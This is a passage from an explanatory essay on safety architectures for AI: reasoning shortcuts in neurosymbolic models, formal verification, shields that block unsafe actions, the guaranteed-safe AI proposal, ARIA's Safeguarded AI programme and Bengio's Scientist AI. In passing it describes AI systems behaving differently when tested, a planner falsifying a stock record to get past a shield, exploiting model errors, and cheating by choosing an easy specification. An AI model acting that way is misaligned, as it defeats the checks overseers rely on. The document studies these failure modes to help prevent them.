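In 2022, John Wentworth argued that models built from logic or probability are no more interpretable than neural networks. His example is a small diagram of causes. The season affects the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram seems clear, but Wentworth says the labels are doing most of the work. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects someone's exercise and bedroom temperature, how these affect their sleep, and how their sleep affects their work. A computer doesn't use the labels at all, so it would run the reordering rule just as well in this form:

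```
if f3(x) < 7 and not f8(x):
    f1(x, 14 * f5(x))
```

Wentworth takes interpretability to mean finding out what the parts of a model correspond to in the world. On this view, checking that a node called "rain" tracks rain is the same kind of work as checking what a neuron tracks. He adds that readable labels can make things worse, because people may think they know what a node means, while with an unlabelled network it is at least obvious that they don't.

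One commenter objected that engineers choose what the symbols in a hand-built system refer to. In the stockroom, for example, they could connect `on_order` to a particular field in the ordering database. Wentworth replied that large hand-written programs have the same problem, and that many ordinary bugs occur because a variable no longer matches its name. For instance, `days_left` might still count vials that expired last week. But he agreed that the problem is much worse when a machine generates the system.

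Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a similar distinction between ordinary software, which does something because a person programmed it to, and generative AI systems, whose particular choices nobody programmed. By that standard, a world model learned by a machine is closer to generative AI than to ordinary software, even if it is written in Python.

Another commenter distinguished between how a model's parts produce its output and what those parts stand for. Symbolic systems clearly help with the first question. If researchers analyzed a neural network and found that it was running a known inference method on a huge diagram of causes, this would be great progress, even if they couldn't yet say what most of the diagram meant. If they built such a system directly, they would know from the start how it produced its output.

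xuan makes a related distinction between structure and naming. Engineers can restrict a learning system to programs built from parts that people understand, such as a trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden change. A pharmacist could then tell whether the model treats demand for flu drugs as seasonal by checking for a cycle, whatever the variables are called. As for the names, xuan suggests that language models could supply them, as they already do for code that someone has deliberately made hard to read. That would probably work well for a cycle. For a variable that a neural network fills in from camera images, the suggested name would still be a guess about what the network has learned to detect.

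### Right answers from wrong concepts

Research on neurosymbolic training shows how such a guess can go wrong. Suppose a pharmacist and a nurse each mark every delivery as arrived or missing. A neural network reads the two marks, and a logic rule raises an alert if they differ. This rule is known as XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true. The hospital trains the network only on whether each alert was correct, because nobody has labelled the marks themselves. The network could then learn to read every mark backwards:

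| True marks | What the network reads | Alert if the marks differ | Pay the supplier if both say "arrived" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived, arrived | Missing, missing | No (right) | No (wrong) |
| Arrived, missing | Missing, arrived | Yes (right) | No (right) |
| Missing, arrived | Arrived, missing | Yes (right) | No (right) |
| Missing, missing | Arrived, arrived | No (right) | Yes (wrong) |

The alerts are always right, so further training on them would correct nothing. The problem appears only when the hospital adds the payment rule. The hospital then pays only for deliveries that never came, even though the rules have been readable all along.

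Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines it as a way of assigning concepts to inputs that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from driving. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Because it must stop for both, a network trained only on when to stop may use `red_light` for both. The car drives correctly, but when it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is "red light". Suppose developers then reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, with a new rule that lets it proceed in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the street. When someone is in the road, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the vehicle drives on towards the person.

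Marconato and colleagues think shortcuts are easy to overlook because people expect symbols to mean what their names suggest, as they do in hand-written logic programs. People can't detect the mistake from accuracy on the training task. A mathematical proof that the car always stops for `pedestrian` would also be of little use if the symbol didn't correspond to actual pedestrians.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) shows how to look for shortcuts before training by counting the concept assignments that satisfy every rule. In its simplest example, a network sorts images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 into four groups, numbered 0 to 3, with one group for each digit. The only rules are that the group numbers for 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must those for 1 and 2. Eight assignments satisfy both rules, but only one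 is correct. If somebody labels an image of a 1, the rules also determine the group for 2, leaving only 0 and 3 in doubt.

Takemura and colleagues prove that a network can mislabel its concepts and still satisfy every rule, even when swapping any two concepts would break a rule. Suppose the concepts are the days of the week, and the only rule is that a delivery arrives two days after the order. Swapping any two days, such as Monday and Tuesday, would break this rule, but moving every day forward by one would not. A network could therefore get every day wrong by the same number of days, from one to six, and still satisfy the rule every time.

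Takemura and colleagues wrote one program that lists the alternative assignments and another that adds constraints until only the right one remains. Checking that no alternatives remain is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of rules, though a stockroom with a few dozen rules would probably be manageable. The analysis covers only systems with explicit rules, and people must specify the right assignment in advance, which is easy for digits but much harder for a concept like harm.

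The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts, but labels cost money. Training on several tasks at once also helps. If the hospital had trained the network on payments as well as alerts, the reversed marks would have caused errors straight away. Requiring the network to reconstruct the original image from its concepts should help when it has merged pedestrians with red lights, because the merged concept has lost information. It wouldn't help with the reversed marks, which contain the same information as the correct ones.

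Developers can also try to detect when the system is uncertain, for example by training several networks and checking whether they interpret the marks differently. But many neurosymbolic systems store a separate probability for each concept, so they can't represent this kind of uncertainty. When both sheets agree, a network that can't tell the two marks apart should assign a 50% chance that both read "arrived" and a 50% chance that both read "missing". A system with separate probabilities has to assign 50% to each sheet, which implies a 50% chance that the sheets disagree.

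Researchers differ somewhat on how far better design can reduce reasoning shortcuts. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, found that the way engineers connect the network to the logic is critical to reducing them. Marconato and colleagues say that changing the architecture can't prevent them by itself. Both can be right, since a better connection may make a wrong reading less likely but can't determine which of two readings is correct if both fit the rules and the data equally well. According to Marconato and colleagues, nobody has yet found an effective remedy that doesn't require a lot of labelling. A language model that can read images might now do much of this labelling cheaply. The symbols would then get their meaning from the natural-language prior, and would also inherit the language model's mistakes.

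### How large a readable model can be

Even if every symbol meant what its name suggests, a model could be too large for anyone to understand. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, the writer gwern proposed that "any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful." xuan replied with three large programs that people do understand, at least in parts: the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan (which simulates light to produce images), and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz.

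Steven Byrnes agreed that gwern had exaggerated, but he thought a readable model would still be too simple for artificial general intelligence. A model of the whole world would need to cover everything from the usual colour of tyres to when a mathematician should try a particular inequality. Byrnes guessed that such a model might be a billion times more complicated than the readable programs researchers had built for handwritten characters. xuan's examples don't really answer this objection, because people designed those simulators, and xuan accepted that automatic methods were still far from being able to do so.

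Another commenter suggested counting the unlabelled parts. If a symbolic model needs 5 of them where a neural network needs 5,000, the symbolic model is easier to understand. If it needs a trillion where the network needs a quadrillion, being a thousand times smaller hardly helps. At a minute per part, a person would need about two working weeks to go through 5,000 parts and 1.9 million years to go through a trillion. PoE-World's 4,000 lines are near the readable end of this range, but they describe only one video game.

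The 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that language models are hard to interpret mainly because they have to represent the enormous range of real and imagined things that human text covers. According to the essay, any model that could predict human text as well as GPT-4 would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its form. It also argues that general intelligence probably requires huge numbers of simple connected units, as in brains, and that matrices, the blocks of numbers that make up a neural network, are the easiest version of this to study. Researchers can copy matrices exactly and read every number in them, which they can't do with living neurons.

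The historical evidence is fairly strong, because neural networks overtook decades of work on hand-built systems for translation and image recognition within a few years. The claim about text rests on intuition, because nobody has built a symbolic model of the same quality for comparison. One commenter who agreed with the conclusion thought the essay attributed too much of the difficulty to the subject matter. Networks also store several concepts in overlapping sets of numbers, for example, which makes them harder to read than they need to be.

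A different commenter argued that the essay undermines itself by expressing optimism about interpretability research, which assumes that people can translate a neural network into a more abstract description. If that translation exists, the commenter said, it is basically a symbolic system that engineers could in principle have built directly.

The essay's author answered that a solution can exist in a form nobody could have found directly. Many neural networks have an exact equivalent as a decision tree, a long series of yes-or-no questions, but searching for the tree directly might take longer than the sun will last. The commenter replied that interpretability researchers look for the procedure the network actually runs, which is a much more useful description than an enormous equivalent tree. Both points seem right. A readable description may well exist, but training a neural network first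 may still be the only practical way to get it.

*Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* argues that combining neural and symbolic methods during training is difficult, because pushing a network gently towards a simpler or more symbolic form leaves it almost as messy as before, while pushing hard severely reduces its performance. It estimates that making networks sparse enough to help interpretability, with few parts active at once, makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. xuan thinks the loss of efficiency depends on the subject, and is probably greater for fine visual detail than for how the parts of a piece of furniture fit together. If so, it would make sense to use a network for seeing and a program for the rest, but that arrangement is also the most exposed to reasoning shortcuts.

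### Ruthenis's plan for a symbolic world model

Thane Ruthenis, who thinks that reading and editing an AI's world model could be enough for alignment, has proposed a way around this trade-off. *Research Agenda*, his post from September 2025, suggests building a process that produces a symbolic world model but doesn't have to learn by manipulating symbols. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People understand complicated things by dividing them into parts. Each step is simple enough to hold in mind, so the world must have a structure that allows this.
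2. The shortest complete description of the world would have the same structure, because it would store any information shared by several parts only once.
3. A powerful enough compression process, given enough varied data, would therefore find that structure.
4. If the process measures length in a language people can read, such as Python, the result will be readable too.
5. The process may need concepts that people don't have. It would still have to define them in Python as briefly as possible, which favours a chain of simple definitions over a neural network with millions of separate numbers.

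In the stockroom, for example, the order form, the delivery note and the next day's count might all contain the number 30. A compressed record would store one delivery of 30 vials and derive the three documents from it. The concept of a delivery would appear because it saves space, even if nobody had built it in.

Finding the shortest description is impossible in general, so the plan depends on good approximations. Ruthenis argues that these must be feasible to compute, since human brains build structured world models with a reasonable amount of computation. But people can't put everything they know into words, and he grants that parts of their world models may be accessible only through intuition. He also acknowledges that short programs can be very hard to read. For example, the winning entries in contests to write the shortest program for a given task are often baffling.

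He divides the work into three problems. The first is learning an abstraction from many examples of what it summarises, and he considers the theory for this well developed. The second is recognising a familiar object in new data, for which he has ideas but no formal statement. The third is finding which pieces of raw data belong together as examples of the same thing, which he has barely started. He hopes to finish in three to five years. A researcher who works on learning programs from data was unconvinced and called the goal "a distant point on a nearly blank map".

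Another commenter objected that powerful predictors have to be complicated, citing a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. The central idea fits in a few lines. Take any program p that predicts the next bit of a sequence, and build a sequence that always does the opposite:

```
next bit     = the opposite of p's prediction
K(sequence)  ≤ K(p) + c
```

For any predictor p, there is a sequence that p gets wrong at every bit. Anyone who has p can easily generate this sequence, so its complexity is at most K(p) + c, where K is the length of the shortest program that produces something and c is a small constant. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. For example, a predictor that can learn any pattern a thousand-page program could produce must be at least roughly a thousand pages long.

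This rules out a short universal predictor, but a useful world model doesn't need to learn every possible pattern, and events in a hospital aren't chosen to defeat its stock system. Ruthenis replies that a model can be long without being disorganized. Wikipedia is far too big for anyone to hold in mind, but people use it easily because they look up only what they need. That answers the objection from the theorem, but Wikipedia was written for human readers. A model produced by compression would not be, and somebody would still have to check what its symbols referred to. Ruthenis expects that reading the finished model would be like understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

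## Proofs and hard constraints

Reading a world model, as Ruthenis hopes people will, only helps if the reader notices the mistakes. The strongest claim for explicit architectures is that computers can check them more reliably than people can. If engineers write the model and the rules in mathematics, formal verification can sometimes prove that no action the system might take will break a rule, even in situations nobody has thought to test.

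### A model, a specification and a verifier

The best-known version of this claim comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They argue that testing can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers can miss serious faults and a system may behave differently when it detects a test. They want evidence of the kind that regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear plants, and their approach has three parts:

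- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including where that description is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

If M is the world model and φ is the specification, a full proof covers only the first of these lines:

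```
proved:   in every future that M allows, the system keeps to φ
assumed:  M allows every future that can really happen
assumed:  φ forbids everything that people wanted to forbid
```

The assumptions are claims about the hospital and about what its staff want, so logic alone can't settle them.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator ranks only one step above having no world model, and the world model in a JEPA-based planner would rank about the same as the simulator. A program like WorldCoder's could rank two steps above the simulator if it described causes and probabilities and human experts had audited all of it. The AI that chooses the actions can be any kind of system, even one nobody can interpret, as long as the verifier can check what it does. A language model could therefore have a guarantee too,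 even if it didn't plan with the explicit world model that the verifier needs.

### How a shield works

One way to enforce a specification is to block bad actions as they come up. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called a shield, which sits between a learning system and its environment. Engineers compute the shield in advance from the specification and a simplified model of the environment, called an abstraction. The abstraction can leave out a lot of detail, but it must allow for every relevant way the environment might behave.

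Suppose the hospital's rule is that controlled drugs, such as morphine, never leave the stockroom without a pharmacist's signature. A robot arm takes vials from a locked cupboard and puts them on a trolley. Once it has started, the arm can't stop, and a porter may take the trolley away at any moment. The planner doesn't control the porter, so it is no use waiting until a vial is about to leave. The shield has to work backwards from the violation:

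```
W₀    = all states in which the rule is still unbroken
Wₖ₊₁  = states in Wₖ with at least one action whose every possible result is in Wₖ
W     = the set that remains when another round removes nothing

allow action a only if every possible result of a is in W
```

For a vial that nobody has signed for, the calculation goes like this:

| Where the vial is | What could happen next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
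| Outside the stockroom | The rule is already broken | Not in W₀ |
| On the trolley | A porter takes it away | Removed in round 1 |
| In the robot's arm | The arm puts it on the trolley | Removed in round 2 |
| In the cupboard | Nothing, if the planner waits | Kept |

All the states with a signature are safe, so the shield blocks only the action of starting the arm for an unsigned vial. It can either give the planner a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the planner has chosen it. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield enforces the rule in any environment that fits the abstraction, and that it blocks an action only if, under the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation.

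In the paper's example, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow or run dry. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit is derived from the six litres that could flow in before the valve can close, rather than written into the rule.

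The guarantee holds only where the abstraction is accurate. In the stockroom, "signed" is a database field, and the abstraction is accurate only if nobody but a pharmacist can fill it in. If the planner can write to that field, as it could when it falsified the stock record, it can sign for the morphine and the shield will release the vial.

### Experiments with shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in small grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The shields for the grid worlds and the car took at most two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface without changing the agent's performance. Shielded agents learned faster in most of the experiments, so the added safety did not reduce performance.

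These conditions were favourable, however. The researchers gave the grid-world shields an exact model. The Seaquest shield took its information directly from the game's simulator, although the agent saw only the screen, so nobody had to work out how a latent state represented oxygen. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that makes shielding easier still by generating the model automatically from a grid world's code and then computing the risk of every action. This method requires source code, which a real setting such as a hospital does not have.

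Hunt (2024), in *Utilization and Synthesis of Symbolic World Models*, argues that symbolic world models are easier to verify than neural ones, and used one to keep a learned policy safe during both training and deployment. Developers using neural world models have usually settled for good test results. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a limit on predicted hazard to the Dreamer design. One version samples plans, predicts the reward and hazard of each, discards those that exceed the limit, and looks for the highest reward among the rest. If too few plans pass, it looks for the lowest hazard instead. LeCun's guardrails would also have to work as limits, because other terms could outweigh them if they were only terms in a sum.

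SafeDreamer committed almost no safety violations on a range of simulated robot tasks, including some where it had only camera images. Earlier methods often broke safety limits this strict, or kept to them but failed at the task. However, SafeDreamer isn't proven to be safe. It learns from experience to predict violations, and a dangerous plan passes its filter if it wrongly predicts that the plan is safe.

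### From proof to statistical bound

When engineers have to learn M from data, they can usually get only a statistical bound. Suppose the robot arm has made 300 picks of ordinary drugs and has never taken morphine by mistake. A model that uses the observed frequency will put the rate of this mistake at zero. But if the true rate were 1%, the arm would have about a 5% chance of making 300 picks without a mistake. So the hospital can say, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%, which at 100 picks a day could still mean an average of about one mistake a day.

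Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built shields that account for this uncertainty. They replaced each estimated probability with a range and required the system to stay safe under the worst values in those ranges. The guarantee holds if all the true values lie within the ranges, which they do with 95% confidence. They tested the shields on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair.

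Their shields met the required level of safety in these tests, while shields built from single best estimates often missed it when samples were limited. With little data, the cautious shields earned less reward, and in one version of Pacman the ranges were at first too wide to build a shield. With more data, rewards came close to those of a shield built from the true probabilities. The tests are a fairly weak check on the guarantee, because each measurement used only 15 episodes and three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a violation would be consistent with a violation rate of 6%.

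Data alone also can't prove that something never happens. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that they have a complete list of possible transitions or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. To use the second assumption in the stockroom, someone would have to promise that no event rarer than, say, one in 10,000 matters.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, show how the guarantee changes with what the shield knows:

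| What the shield has | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| The exact probabilities | Risk stays below a set level from the start of training |
| Probabilities estimated from data | The same kind of limit, with statistical confidence |
| A learned estimate of risk, with no world model | The estimate becomes correct eventually, given enough experience |
| A latent world model (DreamerV3) | Holds only if the model is well calibrated |

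Their method also divides the permitted risk over time. If the hospital accepts a 1% chance per year that an unsigned vial leaves, the shield can allow about 0.003% a day. This prevents small daily risks from adding up to a large one, as they do when a quantilizer makes repeated decisions.

The version in the last row of the table is the closest to the planners that LeCun and others want to build. In Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments, it reliably reduced violations and still earned good rewards. Calibration means that events predicted with a probability of 1% happen about 1% of the time, which would be hard to achieve with a model like V-JEPA 2, whose predictor fails to track hidden objects.

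Some methods limit only the expected, or average, cost of a system's behavior. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) shields a system that has no world model, and its limit depends on the accuracy of a learned critic. A limit on the average doesn't distinguish a stockroom that loses one vial every day from one that loses 100 vials on one day in every hundred, though the two would probably call for different responses.

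### Whether the model is accurate enough

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the guaranteed-safe approach can deliver far less than its proponents promise, because proofs apply to symbols and nobody has a complete symbolic description of the physical world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but the proof didn't cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. Similarly, driverless cars use formal verification for some of their components, but no manufacturer can prove that its cars won't crash.

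Dickson thinks biology is much harder. To prove that a new virus is harmless, researchers would have to simulate several years of its effects on a human body, which has 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell.

One commenter called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. That requires a list of those pathogens and a way to check orders against it, without simulating bodies. The commenter is right about the proposal, but a synthesizer with this guarantee could still make a dangerous virus that isn't on the list.

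Steve Omohundro, one of the 17 authors, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but said that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. This works for the morphine cupboard, because a hospital could buy an arm that stops on command and a trolley that locks, but it doesn't work for patients, whom the hospital can't redesign.

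Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a guarantee can survive an imperfect model. Suppose they have proved that the system keeps to φ in the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. Then, over n steps:

```
chance that the system really keeps to φ  ≥  (1 − ε)ⁿ
```

With one decision a day for a year, the chance is at least 69% if ε is 0.1% and at least 99.6% if ε is 0.001%. A worse model weakens the guarantee but doesn't eliminate it.

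The difficulty is knowing ε. A value measured in ordinary operation will probably be too low for a planner, whose search tends to find the places where the model is wrong, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did in Doom. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that discovers a shortcut it has hardly ever used. The robot's model predicts that the route is safe because its data doesn't include the forklifts there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has more data. He considers this a research agenda, since current methods either already need an accurate model or don't scale to large settings.

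Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour by listing everything that people might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. The stockroom shield treats the porter this way, so it works without predicting when the trolley will leave. The method becomes harder to use as the result depends more on people. If the proof allows for the pharmacist signing anything, a signature is very little evidence that a request is valid. If the proof assumes that pharmacists sign only valid requests, it will fail when a tired pharmacist signs an invalid one.

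A system can also check its assumptions while it runs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a driverless car with monitors that check for conditions its world model doesn't cover and hand control to a simpler backup system. In the stockroom, a nightly count of the morphine could trigger a shutdown of the arm if a vial is missing. This would not prevent the first loss, but it could keep losses from continuing for a month.

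Dalrymple and colleagues' boldest reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would show that accurate world models are possible. That is plausible, but the existence of such a model isn't enough to verify that the AI is safe. The model might be in a latent state that nobody can write a specification for. It also only has to be accurate about the plan the AI carries out, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might choose.

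### Whether anyone can write down "harm"

The signature rule is easy to formalise because it refers only to vials, places and a database field, but it captures very little of what the hospital cares about. A cupboard that never opens would satisfy it. If a patient needs morphine at night and nobody is there to sign, the shield will keep the cupboard shut.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and has disputed cases, and that a measurable substitute may fail once a system optimises for it. They rank specifications from human judges' intuitions, near the bottom, up to a complete account of everything people want. In one option in the middle, the rule is written in logic but neural networks interpret some of its terms. The rule could be that the system never takes an action that leads to `harmed(patient)`, with a network deciding who counts as harmed. That brings back the problem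 of symbol grounding, because the proof would hold for whatever the network had learned to detect.

Proofs and hard constraints require every specification to be something a system can satisfy completely. This is an advantage over a cost function, which a planner can have reason to keep lowering. But the planner still minimises its other costs, so it will look for the lowest-cost plan that the rules allow. If a rule requires a pharmacist's signature on each form, for example, the planner might ask the pharmacist to sign fifty blank forms every Monday.

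A commenter on Dickson's post pointed out that programmers can prove their software never runs two motors in opposite directions, but that it is far harder to prove the software will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through a series of requests that look normal. The specification would have to describe every way the rest of the internet could go wrong. Omohundro replied that his aim is narrower. He wants to make software, cryptography and hardware provably resistant to attack, so that there would be no such bug to exploit.

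Blunt rules avoid the problem. For example, an agent that provably can't connect to anything outside its test environment can't attack Hugging Face. But the same rule would also stop it from ordering heparin, so a rule like this is better suited to testing a system than to everyday use.

### Proofs have become cheap

In 2024, there was serious doubt about whether checking could scale, since even simple properties of software took specialists a long time to prove. Omohundro wrote that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. AI has since gone well beyond that. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which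 a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

No person could read 17 million lines, but nobody has to, because a small program checks them. People can therefore also use a proof from an AI they don't trust. The untrusted system proposes a design with a proof, and a trusted checker accepts or rejects it, a pattern Omohundro calls hugely important.

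Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected modelling and specification to remain the hard part. The Riemann hypothesis fits that prediction well. Mathematicians can state it in one sentence and have agreed on its meaning since 1859, so Claude started with an exact specification and had no physical world to model. Nobody has written an equally exact specification of what it means to run a stockroom safely.

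Some checking is still hard. A vial can be in one of four places, with or without a signature, which makes eight states. Twenty vials have 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations, so a shield that listed them all would be impractical. Engineers can often avoid this by checking the vials one at a time, but they can't easily split up a neural network that controls a power grid. Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that when a system tries to verify the meaning of its own behaviour, even simplified forms of the problem are NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, as with the search for reasoning shortcuts.

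For systems like the power grid, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme, puts more hope in certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. One kind, a barrier function, assigns a number B to every state:

```
B(starting state) ≤ 0
B(s) > 0 in every state that breaks the rule
if B(s) ≤ 0, every permitted step leads to a state with B ≤ 0
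```

If all three lines hold, the system can never break the rule. In the stockroom, B could be the number of morphine vials picked minus the number signed for. It starts at zero, and it stays at or below zero if the arm picks only vials that already have a signature. For a complicated system, a neural network can search for B while a small trusted program checks it.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

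Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas so far. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, launched it, and it runs until the end of 2027. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

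ARIA has since dropped much of that plan, including the phase that would have trained specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA put the £18 million set aside for that phase into open-source tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple also expects AI companies to use the tools in training, because a proof has to cover every case and is harder to cheat on than a set of tests. A model could still cheat if it were also allowed to write the specification, by choosing one that is easy to satisfy.

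According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme then cancelled a planned second round of work on physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains, and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. These range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, cites the pace of AI progress as one reason for the changes and says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

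Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because the world model mostly has to describe software. An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a manned helicopter. The new projects will test whether AI can make such proofs affordable for much larger systems. The FAR.AI talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but argues that it is no substitute for work on AI safety itself. A verified firewall can keep out an attacking language model or planner, but it doesn't give either one the right goals.

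In the thesis, Ammann largely agrees with Dickson about where the difficulty lies. As AI takes over the proofs, people's trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is also funding ways for people to write and audit these. Ammann treats another of Dickson's objections as an open problem, namely how a buyer can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them.

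SAILS, a team from the first round, studies how AI could make pharmaceutical supply chains more reliable, a problem close to that of the hospital stockroom. The chief executive and chief technology officer of the start-up HASH lead the team. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the supply chains. It is now working with companies to build and test AI systems for those supply chains.

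## World models without goals of their own

Proofs and shields restrain a system that already has a goal. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, instead wants to build an AI system that knows a great deal about the world but has no preference about what happens in it. In the hospital example, this system would only estimate the risk of each proposed order, and the pharmacists or another AI system would decide which order to place.

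### Knowledge and goals

A planner keeps its knowledge in its world model and its goals in its cost function. An engineer could delete the cost function and the search and still use the world model to answer questions about orders, but it wouldn't place any. The separation isn't always complete, because in some systems, such as MuZero, the goal partly determines what the world model learns. A JEPA trained on video comes closer to having knowledge without a goal.

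A language model produces probabilities for the next word, and a program acts on them by picking a word, so the same probabilities are used both to predict text and to act. Training the model to behave better changes the same weights that hold its knowledge. If a pharmacist asks whether the heparin will last until Friday, no engineer can separate what the model has learned about heparin from what it has learned about pleasing the person who asks.

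*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into the actions available to a system, its preferences about outcomes, and its intelligence. They want a system that is highly intelligent but has few available actions and almost no preferences. In their example, a classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no preference, but it acquires one if developers give one class double weight. They accept that a language model with only pretraining has no goals as a predictor of text, but say that further training or a surrounding program can easily give it some.

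It is hard to define exactly what it means for a system to have no goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that people can describe any system with inputs and outputs as pursuing a goal, even a rock, whose goal could be to roll downhill. Bengio's approach therefore needs a test that distinguishes a predictor from a planner.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a design called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that would explain the data. The other answers questions by weighing what each theory predicts by how likely the theory is:

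```
P(harm | order) = sum over theories of  P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, order)
```

Suppose the system has two theories about demand for the antibiotic, and the pharmacists want to know the risk of running short tomorrow:

| Theory | Probability | Risk if they order tonight | Risk if they wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal demand | 90% | 0% | 1% |
| An outbreak has begun | 10% | 1% | 60% |
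| Weighted average | | 0.1% | 6.9% |

A system that used only the more likely theory would put the risk of waiting at 1%, which the pharmacists might accept to save 30 euros. The average across both theories is almost 7%. If a ward then reports a rise in use that is ten times as likely in an outbreak as without one, the probability of an outbreak goes up to 53% and the risk of waiting to 32%.

The proposal describes three uses for such a system: helping scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping researchers build more powerful AI safely. To check an agent's action, the system would estimate the chance that the action causes harm, and a program would block it if that chance was too high.

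*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design. The design's central part, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. An Explainer suggests other statements that might bear on the answer, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities too. People can read the statements, but the paper only partly solves the problem of getting the system to reveal everything it has learned.

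The training data also differs from a language model's. Before training, software labels each item as either an established fact, such as a direct measurement, or something that somebody said. "The record lists 30 vials" would be a fact about the record, and the Predictor would separately estimate whether the cupboard contains 30 vials, using everything else it has learned. This is a sensible precaution against false entries, but the paper gives only requirements for the labelling, not a finished algorithm.

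The sorting should also stop the Predictor from imitating people. It would learn that people lie to protect themselves without learning to lie itself. Michael Cohen, a co-author of both papers, had argued alongside Marcus Hutter that pure imitation is probably safe, but that argument was only about extinction, so the two positions are compatible.

### What LawZero has built

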